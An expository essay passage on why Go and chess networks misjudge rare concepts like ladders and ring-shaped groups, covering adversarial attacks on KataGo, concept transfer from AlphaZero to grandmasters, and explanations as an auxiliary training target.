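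The two planes make the concept much easier to learn from human games. A network only has to learn that strong players tend to run where the escape plane contains a 1, instead of working out from many scattered decisions that stones along a diagonal path matter. The developers had already supplied most of the description whose length was compared earlier with the concept's benefit.

The planes also carried information that the network could not have obtained by itself. AlphaGo used a *convolutional network*, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points, so a stone's influence spreads a little further with every layer. The published layer sizes imply that a stone more than 13 lines from a point could not affect the network's score for a move there, except through planes computed in advance. The ladder from D4 ends 14 columns to the right of E4, which is beyond that range.

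Silver and colleagues also trained a version with only the first 20 planes, which left out the two ladder planes and 26 others. It predicted human moves with 54.7 percent accuracy, compared with 55.4 percent for the full version. But it won only 38 percent of its games against the full version when neither used search. Silver and colleagues removed all 28 planes together, so it is unknown how much of this loss came from removing the ladder planes.

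AlphaGo Zero received none of this help. After three hours of training, it was greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner. It later discovered standard corner openings, endgame technique and how groups live or die. Its developers were surprised that it understood ladders only much later in training, but they gave no measurements of this.

Tian and colleagues did measure it. Their program, ELF OpenGo, trained on about 20 million self-play games using 2,000 graphics processors. An earlier prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked among the top 30 in the world. In some of those games, the prototype's estimate of its chances of winning suddenly dropped, which Tian and colleagues took as a sign of weaknesses such as misread ladders, but the professionals could not hold on to the advantage.

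For the ladder test, they collected 100 games in which a ladder occurred from those the prototype had played on a server for Go programs. From each game they took the position in which the ladder was decided, and added its rotations and reflections. They counted how often successive versions of their main model made a mistake in these positions.

The error rate fluctuated a good deal. It generally fell while the training step size stayed constant, rose when the researchers reduced the step size, and then fell again. Increasing the search from 1,600 simulations to 6,400 generally helped, but the model still made mistakes at both settings late in training. In one example, it played out a ladder as Black because it wrongly predicted a gain from doing so.

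These error rates do not apply to ordinary play, because Tian and colleagues chose the positions for their ladders. But they show that search alone was not enough. The D4 ladder lasts 58 moves from White's first step to the capture, so 1,600 simulations could reach the end several times over if enough of them followed the chase. Whether they do depends on the network, which guides the search toward certain moves and evaluates the positions along the way.

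AlphaGo Zero's ratings also suggest that a network learns only part of what its search can find. Silver and colleagues rated a larger version, trained for 40 days, at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. Its network rated 3,055 without search. The gap would have been small if the network had learned everything the search could find.

In KataGo, Wu went back to giving the network ladder information. Four of the network's 18 input planes come from a ladder calculation. Three mark the stones that a ladder could capture now, one turn ago and two turns ago, and the fourth marks the points where a move would catch the opponent in a ladder. Wu also trained a version without the Go-specific inputs and two small adjustments to the way games end. It needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu did not test the ladder planes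 separately.

KataGo trains by self-play from random moves, but its handling of ladders does not prove that self-play teaches them, because separate code reads the ladders and gives the network the answer as input. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), these inputs solved KataGo's ladder problem, though the program remained vulnerable in other ways, most notably when a group of stones formed a ring.

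### Too little data or the wrong network?

Missing data is a better explanation for misread ladders in programs trained on human games, where ladders are rarely played out, than in AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo. Those two programs started from random play, without an expert's habit of avoiding ladders, and could explore a chase in their searches. Tian and colleagues suspect that the network is the problem. They write that a human beginner understands ladders after a few examples, but that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias and end up memorizing particular situations. They did not test this by training a different kind of network.

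AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had 39 convolutional layers in its main part, enough for a stone in one corner to influence the evaluation of the opposite corner, so distance was not the obstacle for these later programs. Ladders are hard because every step depends on the step before. A player reads the moves in order, but a network has to produce its evaluation in one pass through its layers. Before deep networks came into use in Go, *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) argued that judging a long ladder without playing it out, if possible at all, would be far harder than a deep and narrow search.

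Some designers tried to build the geometry of the ladder into the network. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes diagonal filters meant to detect stones along the path a ladder would take. A more general solution is the *transformer*, a network that can pass information directly between any two points on the board.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared the two designs. One network had ten convolutional blocks, and the other, called ResTNet, had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. They trained both to predict moves in the same million online games between strong human players.

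To find out what the networks had learned about ladders, Ju and colleagues froze them and trained a small added output, the "ladder head", to predict whether a group would escape. The ladder head could use only what the frozen network computed. They trained it on about 1.66 million ladder positions from the online Go server Tygem, half of them escapes and half captures, and tested it on 166,500 others. It was right in 59 percent of the test positions with the convolutional network and 80 percent with ResTNet.

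Both networks learned from the same games, so missing data cannot explain the difference between them. This difference is better evidence for Tian and colleagues' suspicion than the errors of ELF OpenGo, which had only one design. It is still indirect evidence about play, because Ju and colleagues measured how easily a ladder's outcome could be read from the network, not whether the network chose the right move. They also counted an answer as wrong whenever the ladder head was undecided, so the 59 percent score, though close to chance, may understate what the network had learned about ladders. The main network was also frozen, so the experiment does not show how well a convolutional network could do if all of it were trained on labeled ladders.

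In matches against four versions of KataGo, ResTNet won 61 percent of its games and the convolutional network 54 percent. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Neither comparison measures ladder play separately, but if designs like these replace convolutional networks, the older programs' difficulties with ladders may turn out to be partly due to the networks available at the time.

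Ju and colleagues' collection shows that situations in which a ladder is at stake are common in human games, as GoGoD's encyclopedia also reports, but it does not show that those games also contain how the ladders turn out. They kept at most one position per game, so well over a million games must have contained a ladder pattern. hanspi's search of professional games, by contrast, found a stretch of ladder in only about one in 2,000. Ju and colleagues do not explain how they decided whether a group could escape. A ladder search like AlphaGo's could have labeled the positions even if nobody played the chase. If the labels instead came from the moves that followed, these online players ran out ladders far more often than professionals do.

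So what a program learns from may still matter. Tomlin and colleagues tried to detect four Go patterns in the internal activations of two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and the other trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for winning. Ladders were the hardest pattern to detect in both networks, but they were easier to detect in the reinforcement-learning network. The imitating network also often misplayed ladders, though the researchers report this only as an anecdote. They compared only one network of each kind, so other differences between the two could explain the result. Ju and colleagues kept the data constant and varied the design. Separating the effects of data and design would require training each design once on human games and once on self-play, then testing all four networks on the same ladders.

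Self-play could also produce fewer examples of ladders as a program improves, because a program that has learned to avoid them stops playing them out. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its most recent 500,000 games, so played-out ladders may have become rare in its data, as they are in professional records. This might contribute to the ups and downs that Tian and colleagues saw, although they did not count the ladders in their training games.

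A program may also have the data but get too little feedback from it. AlphaGo Zero's value output was trained only on who won each game. If White lost thirty stones in a ladder and then lost the game, the result did not single out the ladder. Wu trained KataGo to also predict the final score and the final owner of every point on the board. Misjudging an area then produces a large error in that area, which Wu thinks gives the network more direct feedback on what it got wrong. Removing these extra predictions slowed training by a factor of about 1.65, slightly more than removing all the Go-specific inputs did. Wu again measured overall strength, not how well the program handled ladders.

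*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) examines a program that works out whether a group of stones can survive. Its network had trained on 2.5 million games of self-play that started from problems in a textbook. It still badly misjudged positions with a trick in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return, plausibly because the trick is rare and seldom came up in training. In one problem that White can win, the network put the value at 0.99 in Black's favor after White's correct first move. As the search went deeper, the estimate moved to −0.95, and the program solved the problem.

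Shih and colleagues think the pattern may have been too uncommon in the training data, and they suggest adding more positions with such patterns. The amount of search needed helps explain why self-play did not correct the network. The faster of their two solvers examined about 23,000 positions to solve this problem, but the program used only 400 simulations per move in training. A search that small would probably often have missed the trick, and the network would then have been trained on targets that repeated its misjudgment.

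## Teaching with positions chosen to make a concept matter

Shih and colleagues suggest adding positions in which a rare pattern matters. People already teach board games in a similar way. Chess students solve puzzles on a theme, such as sacrifices, and Go students solve life-and-death problems, in which they work out whether a group can survive. Nearly every position in collections like these is decisive.

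In the earlier calculation, learning a rare concept reduced the total loss by only 200 nats out of 1.5 million, because the concept was decisive in just 100 of a million ordinary positions. If a teacher gives the learner only those 100 positions, learning the concept still reduces the loss by 200 nats, but the total loss without it is about 230, or 2.3 per position.

However, a puzzle collection can create its own shortcut. If White should run in every ladder problem, a learner can solve them all by always running. A learner given a chess puzzle also knows there is something to find, which nobody tells a player during a game. One remedy is to include similar positions with different answers, like Pandanet's two exercises that differ only in the position of one white stone.

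### What one pair can rule out

A *contrast pair* is two situations that differ only in whether the concept applies. Suppose that ladder breakers and white stones on star points occur together in thousands of games, as in the earlier example. Two rules then explain White's moves equally well: "run if a white stone blocks the ladder" and "run if White has a stone on a star point, not counting the one in atari".

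Two otherwise empty boards can each show the ladder from D4 with one added white stone, at M12 on the first board and M15 on the second. Neither point is a star point. The stone at M12 breaks the ladder, but the one at M15 is too far from the chase to help. White should therefore run on the first board and give up the stone at D4 on the second. A learner with the star-point rule would give it up on both. If the added stones were at K10 and D16 instead, which are both star points, the same learner would run on both boards, even though the ladder still works when the added stone is at D16.

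A model that relies only on features the two boards share has to give running the same probability $p$ on both. Its loss on the pair is then at least

$$\log\frac{1}{p} + \log\frac{1}{1-p} \;\ge\; \log 4 \approx 1.39 \text{ nats},$$

while a model with the ladder concept can bring the loss close to zero. The thousands of ordinary games add nothing to this difference. If describing the ladder takes 200 nats, 145 such pairs are enough to make it worthwhile.

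A single pair is still consistent with other rules. "Run if White has a stone on the twelfth row" also fits M12 and M15, and ruling it out takes another example, such as a breaker at O14. The teacher has to either think of such rules or vary the positions enough to exclude rules they haven't thought of.

The teacher can supply the right answers, or the program can play the positions out and learn from the results. DAgger also adds situations to the training data, but the learner's mistakes determine which ones.

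### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used chosen chess positions to teach people ideas that no human teacher had named. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess from self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. A preprint of the study appeared in 2023 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

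Their method starts from moves AlphaZero considered but did not play. For a given position, they took the line of moves that its search preferred and a line that the search rated lower or visited less. They then looked for a pattern in the network's activations that separates the two. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations in one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of the inferior one. A concept is a list of weights $v$, one per activation, that solves

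$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The quantity $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small makes most of the weights zero. For example, if one neuron were more active throughout the preferred line, a weight on that neuron alone would be enough to satisfy the inequality. The inequality has to hold by some margin, since otherwise setting every weight to zero would satisfy it.

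Some plans are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. In those cases the inequality is reversed, and the concept's score stays lower in the preferred line. The method can pick up an avoided outcome because the inferior line contains it. To narrow the candidates, Schut and colleagues added more inferior lines that branched off later. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between those could be arbitrary.

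The starting positions came from AlphaZero's games and were ones where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61 percent against the weaker. Something it had learned late in training probably mattered in those positions, even if nobody could say what it was.

Many of the resulting vectors were useless or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could help another network. For each vector, they collected positions in which it separated the preferred line from an inferior one. They chose as the student the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions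 and tested it on the rest.

After 50 passes through a small set of examples, students reached a level on their concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training. They improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on random test positions, so the examples taught more than the concept. Positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagree may be more instructive in general.

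Schut and colleagues also wanted concepts that were new to people. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. A concept's novelty score compares how well the two sets of directions can reconstruct it:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2.$$

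Here $u_i^h$ are the directions from human games and $u_i^a$ are those from AlphaZero's games. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games represent the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. But the score measures what appears in games, and a grandmaster could know an idea without having had many chances to play it.

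Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each worked on three or four concepts. They attempted four puzzles per concept, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
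|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. The two resulting positions differ only in where that pawn stands. In AlphaZero's line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. White stands better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, where it leaves Black's king exposed, and is lost otherwise. The two positions are in effect a contrast pair for whether the sacrifice works.

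The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues concede that it is hard to say exactly what the concept's examples have in common, so whatever the grandmaster learned did not come from a definition. The grandmasters also saw AlphaZero's predicted continuation of the game, so they had more to learn from than its moves alone.

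Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes in this pattern that add up to 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.32. If the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

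Practice could explain part of the gain. By the last phase, each grandmaster had studied 12 or 16 puzzles whose answer was often a quiet, odd-looking move, and may have started looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think top players are less likely to be affected because they routinely look for hidden ideas. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles could have settled the question, as the random positions helped to do for the networks, but all four grandmasters studied the concepts on which they were later tested.

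### Groups that form a ring

The stronger version of AlphaZero could serve as a teacher because it already had the concepts. But in Go, researchers found a concept that all the leading programs they examined seemed to lack.

A *cyclic group* is a group of stones that forms a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent can capture it like any other group. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research, describes how an attacker captures such a ring from KataGo. The attacker builds a group inside KataGo's area, lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds the surrounding stones. KataGo has many chances to save its ring but does not take them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

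*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found the attack by training a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. In its searches, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's. The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it plays well beyond human strength. Even with ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games.

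The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

Wu has suggested that KataGo's network misjudges rings because of how it counts liberties. A convolutional network can count the liberties of a long group by passing a running total from stone to stone, which works if the group has ends. In a ring, the total can come around again, so the network counts the same liberties twice and rates a dying group as safe. A correct method would be more complicated, and Wu estimates that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Learning that method would therefore have lowered KataGo's average loss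 very little.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points to self-play as another likely cause, because the program meets only an opponent that plays as it does. A player that rates a ring as safe has no reason to attack it. Rings can then appear on the board without being captured, so their capture is an avoided outcome as well as a rare condition.

Part of the evidence that the ring itself causes the problem comes from comparing two positions that differed in a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The network's activations were similar up to a certain layer, then diverged strongly in a few places. Later training on ring positions changed activations in the same places.

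### Adding the missing positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with such a ring. Wu created these positions by hand and later added others that players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played the games out itself, so nobody had to supply the right moves.

The original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. After further training, the attacker won 47 percent of its games with a slightly different ring when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses.

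| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no ring positions | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defense | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
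| Transformer program | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that success against a known attack is weak evidence of success against the next one. The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attack that beat its predecessor, but it lost to an attacker that used a larger, longer ring. The table does not show whether KataGo was getting better or worse, because the attackers and the amount of search differ.

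For the nine-round defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against that attacker at 256 visits, but the next attacker usually found another weakness. Every attacker used a ring, but the rings varied in size and place, as did the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and the variants no harder to deal with, but what KataGo learned from one version did not carry over reliably to others.

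A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions also found a ring that worked. It was trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the final network. It beat that network in 81 percent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but in only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. The defense had made rings harder to exploit, especially when KataGo could search for longer.

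Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer program to test whether convolution was to blame. Self-play brought it to roughly the level of top human players, but it still lost to rings. Ju and colleagues had a more encouraging result with their mixed network, against which the attack's probability of success was 24 percent, compared with 70 percent against the convolutional one. But they measured this on 24 games from the original study, whereas Tseng and colleagues let the attacker adapt. Ju and colleagues also trained their networks on human games instead of self-play. In July 2026 KataGo announced that its main self-play run would switch to transformers. Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that this change alone will remove the weakness.

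Training on ring positions also could not prepare KataGo for a weakness unrelated to rings. In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo lets the opponent capture two stones and needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The attacker won 91 percent of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, but that was not enough, probably because the rule so rarely changes which move is right.

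### Finding out what is missing

A teacher who chooses positions has to know, at least roughly, what the learner lacks. Many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo to practice and analyze games since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited rings before their attacker. Schut and colleagues could locate missing concepts by comparing a weaker version of AlphaZero with a stronger one. That would not have worked for rings if both versions misjudged them. Other programs were little help either. The attacker had trained only against KataGo and could not beat an amateur by ordinary play, yet it won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

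Training an attacker can look for unknown gaps, but it takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round defense, the attacks took 18 times as much as the training against them. An attacker that has one winning method also gains little from finding another, so each round may add only one kind of ring to the data.

More examples might eventually teach the general concept. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, finding new attacks took more computation than attacking KataGo before any repair. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and they propose more efficient ways of generating varied ones. Ring positions also made up less than 1 percent of the games in KataGo's own repair, so the failure of that repair does not rule out teaching the general concept with chosen positions.

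Still, people need far fewer examples. Tseng and colleagues observe that anyone who understands the attack can easily tell a novice how to defend against it. One sentence is enough to explain that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group, so the player needs to count its liberties.

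## Explanations as a training signal

Novices who already know what a capture and a liberty are learn something from a sentence about rings of stones that they would not learn from a record of moves. If White abandons the stone at D4, the reason could be that the ladder works, that another part of the board is more urgent, or that White never runs from atari. The record fits all three. A teacher who adds "because the ladder works" identifies the reason. If the teacher also says that White should run when there is a white stone at K10, the novice learns the right move in a position that never arose. Together, the two statements serve as a contrast pair without a second board. Similarly, the gardener can tell the apprentice on a dry morning that wet soil needs no water.

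A network at the start of training hasn't learned what the words in an explanation refer to. Researchers have still used explanations to train such networks, for example by making the network predict the explanation.

### Predicting the explanation as well as acting

The network turns what the agent observes into an internal representation $h$, a list of numbers. One output, the policy head, computes action probabilities from $h$. A second output, the explanation head, generates text from the same $h$, word by word. Training reduces the combined loss

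$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda \sum_{j} \log \frac{1}{q(w_j \mid h, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the explanation head gives to the correct next word $w_j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. The first term can be the behavioral cloning loss or a reinforcement learning loss. Both terms depend on $h$, so training adjusts the layers that compute $h$ to serve both outputs. Predicting the explanation is an *auxiliary task*: it matters only for its effect on the network, and the agent doesn't need the explanation head when it acts.

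Suppose an agent has to pick one of several objects, and the right one always stands out in both color and shape. A policy that goes by color has the same action loss as one that goes by shape, so training on actions alone doesn't require the network to learn shape. Suppose the explanation also names the object's shape, which is one of 11 equally common shapes. A network that doesn't represent shape has an average loss of at least $\log 11$, or about 2.4 nats, on that word. Reducing this loss therefore trains the network to represent shape in $h$.

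Training on explanations doesn't force the policy to use the shape. The network could represent the shape and include it in the explanation while its actions still depend on color, and neither term of the loss would increase. Only an experiment can show whether the policy changes too.

### Finding the odd one out

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) ran several such experiments with reinforcement learning agents in simulated rooms. Each room held four objects. One was unique in a single respect, such as being the only green one, and the agent earned a reward for choosing it. The objects' other features came in pairs, for instance two triangles and two squares, so the agent had to compare all four objects. In a two-dimensional version, the objects varied in color, shape, texture and position. In a three-dimensional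 version, size replaced shape, and the agent often had to remember objects that were out of view.

The simulator produced descriptions and explanations as text. When the agent was next to an object, or facing it in 3D, the text described the object, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chose an object, the text explained the result, as in "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". For a wrong choice, it listed the features that the object shared with others. The agents had to predict this text but never received it as input, and they started with no knowledge of English.

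In a harder set of tasks, the agents had to learn to experiment. Each episode had four trials. Only one of color, shape and texture counted throughout the episode, and the agent couldn't observe which. In the first three trials, no object was unique, but the agent had a "magic wand" that could change one feature of one object. If it made an object unique in color, picked it and got a reward, color was the feature that counted. In the fourth trial, the wand stopped working, three objects were each unique in a different feature, and the right choice earned ten times the usual reward.

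The easy experiments started with four matching objects, so the agent could make one unique by transforming it and then pick it. In the hard ones, the features came in pairs. With two red and two blue objects, for example, turning a red one blue left the *other* red object unique, so the agent had to pick that one.

| Task | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3% | 61.9% |
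| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Experiments, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experiments, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Choosing at random among the four objects would be right 25 percent of the time. Lampinen and colleagues trained only three to five agents per condition, but scores within a condition differed by much less than these gaps.

The 2D agents without explanations scored 62 percent largely because they learned to solve the task when position was the relevant feature and, to a lesser extent, when color was. They hardly learned to use shape or texture. When Lampinen and colleagues simplified the task so that only position and color mattered, explanations made no difference. The explanations helped with the features that agents would otherwise have hardly learned.

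In the experimentation tasks, the text also named the feature that mattered, which the agent's experiments were meant to discover. The agents couldn't read this text and had no text at all during testing, but a training target that states the hidden variable is about as helpful as an explanation can be.

### Features that always occur together

Another experiment tested a confounded concept. During training, the right object was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so the rewards were equally consistent with all three rules. In the test, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture, while the fourth had no unique feature.

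Agents trained without explanations chose the object with the unique color 55 percent of the time, the unique shape 24 percent and the unique texture 15 percent. Other agents learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one kind of feature. Those trained on color explanations chose by color 95.5 percent of the time, those trained on shape explanations chose by shape 87.5 percent, and those trained on texture explanations chose by texture 86.2 percent. All the agents received the same rewards. In this experiment, the policy mostly used the feature that the explanations had added to the shared representation.

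The object with the unique shape always had the unique color too. The agents could still learn that "triangle" refers to a shape, because a triangle could be red in one episode and green in the next. If every triangle had been red, the explanations would have been as ambiguous as the rewards.

### Which explanations helped

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether any extra prediction task would have worked as well. Explanations picked at random and unrelated to the room did not help. Explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent had just done led to much slower learning in the basic 2D task and no learning in the experiments. Reconstructing the whole image was neither necessary nor sufficient, even though it provides far more information at every step. Spending half the episodes on a simpler game, in which the agent fetched an object with a named property, did not help much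 either, although that game also required the agent to recognize the properties.

Giving the agents the explanations as input did not help either. Agents that received explanations and also had to predict them did worse than agents that only predicted them, presumably because they could copy the text without working anything out. Some of these comparisons used only two or three agents per condition.

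The agents learned to predict much of the text well before they mastered the task. That order fits the idea that the explanations first made the features available and the policy then learned to use them.

### When naming the cause made no difference

Hase and Bansal (2021) had found much less favorable results in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*. They built an artificial task in which the language model RoBERTa classified sequences of 20 numbers. One sequence, for example, starts with 962 and 1, and its label depends on whether the rest contains more 80s than 40s. Its explanation is the list 962, 80, 40, 17, 27. The number 962 identifies a group of sequences that share this explanation. If the second number in a sequence is 1, the label depends on comparing 80s with 40s, and if it is 2, on comparing 17s with 27s.

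Here the explanations were inputs. For each sequence, the program looked up explanations attached to other training examples and added them to the sequence. With 5,000 training examples, this raised accuracy by about 37 percentage points, to more than 98 percent. Without explanations, the model reached only 87 percent, even with 50,000 examples.

Hase and Bansal then shortened the explanation to the two numbers that determined the label. Accuracy was only about 75 percent, even though the model no longer had to work out which pair to compare. A model gets that score if it answers "yes" whenever the first number of *either* pair is the more frequent one. This rule is always right in the half of test sequences where the two pairs agree, and right half the time in the rest.

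Hase and Bansal think the model could not distinguish the two added numbers, which were instructions, from the rest of the sequence. In another test, they kept the full explanation but added 5 to every number in it. The model did poorly with little data but learned the code when it had more.

Even the full explanation failed when the two pairs always agreed in training. The model again scored no more than about 75 percent in tests where they could disagree. The concept in the odd-one-out experiment was also confounded, but explanations worked there. A likely reason for the difference is that this model only had to predict the label. Both pairs predicted it equally well, so nothing in training taught the model to use the explanation to choose between them. Lampinen and colleagues' agents had to predict the explanation itself, and the loss on that prediction differed between features even when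 the reward did not.

Hase and Bansal also tried three existing collections of sentences with human explanations and found no statistically significant improvement. In one collection, with 5,000 training examples, adding explanations changed accuracy from 84.2 to 84.5 percent, while doubling the number of examples added 1.3 points. They also cite four earlier studies that trained language models to produce explanations along with answers, and the answers did not improve in any of them.

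### What separates success from failure

One difference is that the agents in the rooms could connect the words to what they perceived, because they had seen thousands of objects next to their descriptions. The shortened number explanations named the right feature, but the model had not learned to treat them as descriptions of anything.

In *FOSSIL*, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) trained agents by imitation on grid-world tasks, using recordings that included mistakes, and gave them written feedback on their actions as input. Success with new combinations of color and shape rose from 15 to 68 percent. Numerical rewards given about as often worked equally well, at just under 70 percent. But when the target object was in a kind of location that never occurred in training, agents with written feedback succeeded only 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with numerical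 rewards. McCallum and colleagues suspect that the agents had not properly connected words for spatial relations to what they saw.

The explanation also has to fit the specific example. In the odd-one-out tasks, text about the right room but the wrong action was much less useful. One human explanation in Hase and Bansal's data is "Not all babies are blonde", which explains one example but helps little with most others. Their method never showed the model an example's own explanation, which may be part of why it failed on real sentences, though Hase and Bansal could not determine the cause.

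Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, varied what the text was about. Their agents moved through small grid worlds with hidden rules and had to predict a description of their position, their goal, the next step toward it, the effect of their last action, and what they were carrying. They did better than agents without the text on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty and on 40 percent of the hard ones. Neither group could solve the hardest. On one medium task, predicting only the goal and the next step helped little, while predicting the agent's position and the effect of its last action worked well, even with no mention of the goal.

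Finally, the explanation has to affect a part of the network that the policy uses. If the explanation head had separate layers, it could learn perfect explanations without changing the policy. Nasir and colleagues attached it to the same features that the policy used and measured how they changed. In their agents, a simple classifier could more easily tell from the features whether the target was visible. In agents without the text, the features collapsed to fewer independent dimensions during training.

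An explanation can satisfy all of this and still add nothing if the learner already has the information. That may be why agents that received written feedback as input gained little from also predicting it. In McCallum and colleagues' experiment, predicting the feedback raised success with new combinations only from 68.0 to 69.7 percent.

### Learning from recordings alone

The agents in *Tell me why!* acted for themselves during training and saw the results, which a learner that only has demonstrations cannot do. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, repeated the confounded task with behavioral cloning. An expert always chose the object that was unique in color, shape and texture, and the learner copied these choices while predicting explanations. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature, and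 the learners again consistently chose the one that was unique in the feature the explanations had named. Explanations can therefore teach a concept that the demonstrated actions don't distinguish from others.

The 2023 study also tested learners on a condition missing from their training data, this time without explanations. In a system of five variables, A to E, an expert first changed each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to make one of them as large as possible. D never influenced E in the training recordings, but it did in the test, where changing D was often the best way to increase E. The learners had copied the expert's habit of experimenting, so they discovered the new connection and came close to the highest possible reward. They did much worse when they could only observe the system. They also generalized poorly when trained on 195 different causal structures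 instead of 1,277.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the wand experiments to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Unlike the agents, Chinchilla had already learned the words before the experiment. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three kinds of feature mattered. The model could handle a new episode in which the third kind mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

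### Can a learner explain a concept without using it?

The loss allows an agent to name a feature without acting on it, as the example with color and shape showed, and the four studies that Hase and Bansal cite suggest that this happens. The confounded task is a good behavioral test because an agent passes only if it acts on the feature it has learned to name. Most agents did, but those trained on shape or texture explanations chose a different object about one time in eight.

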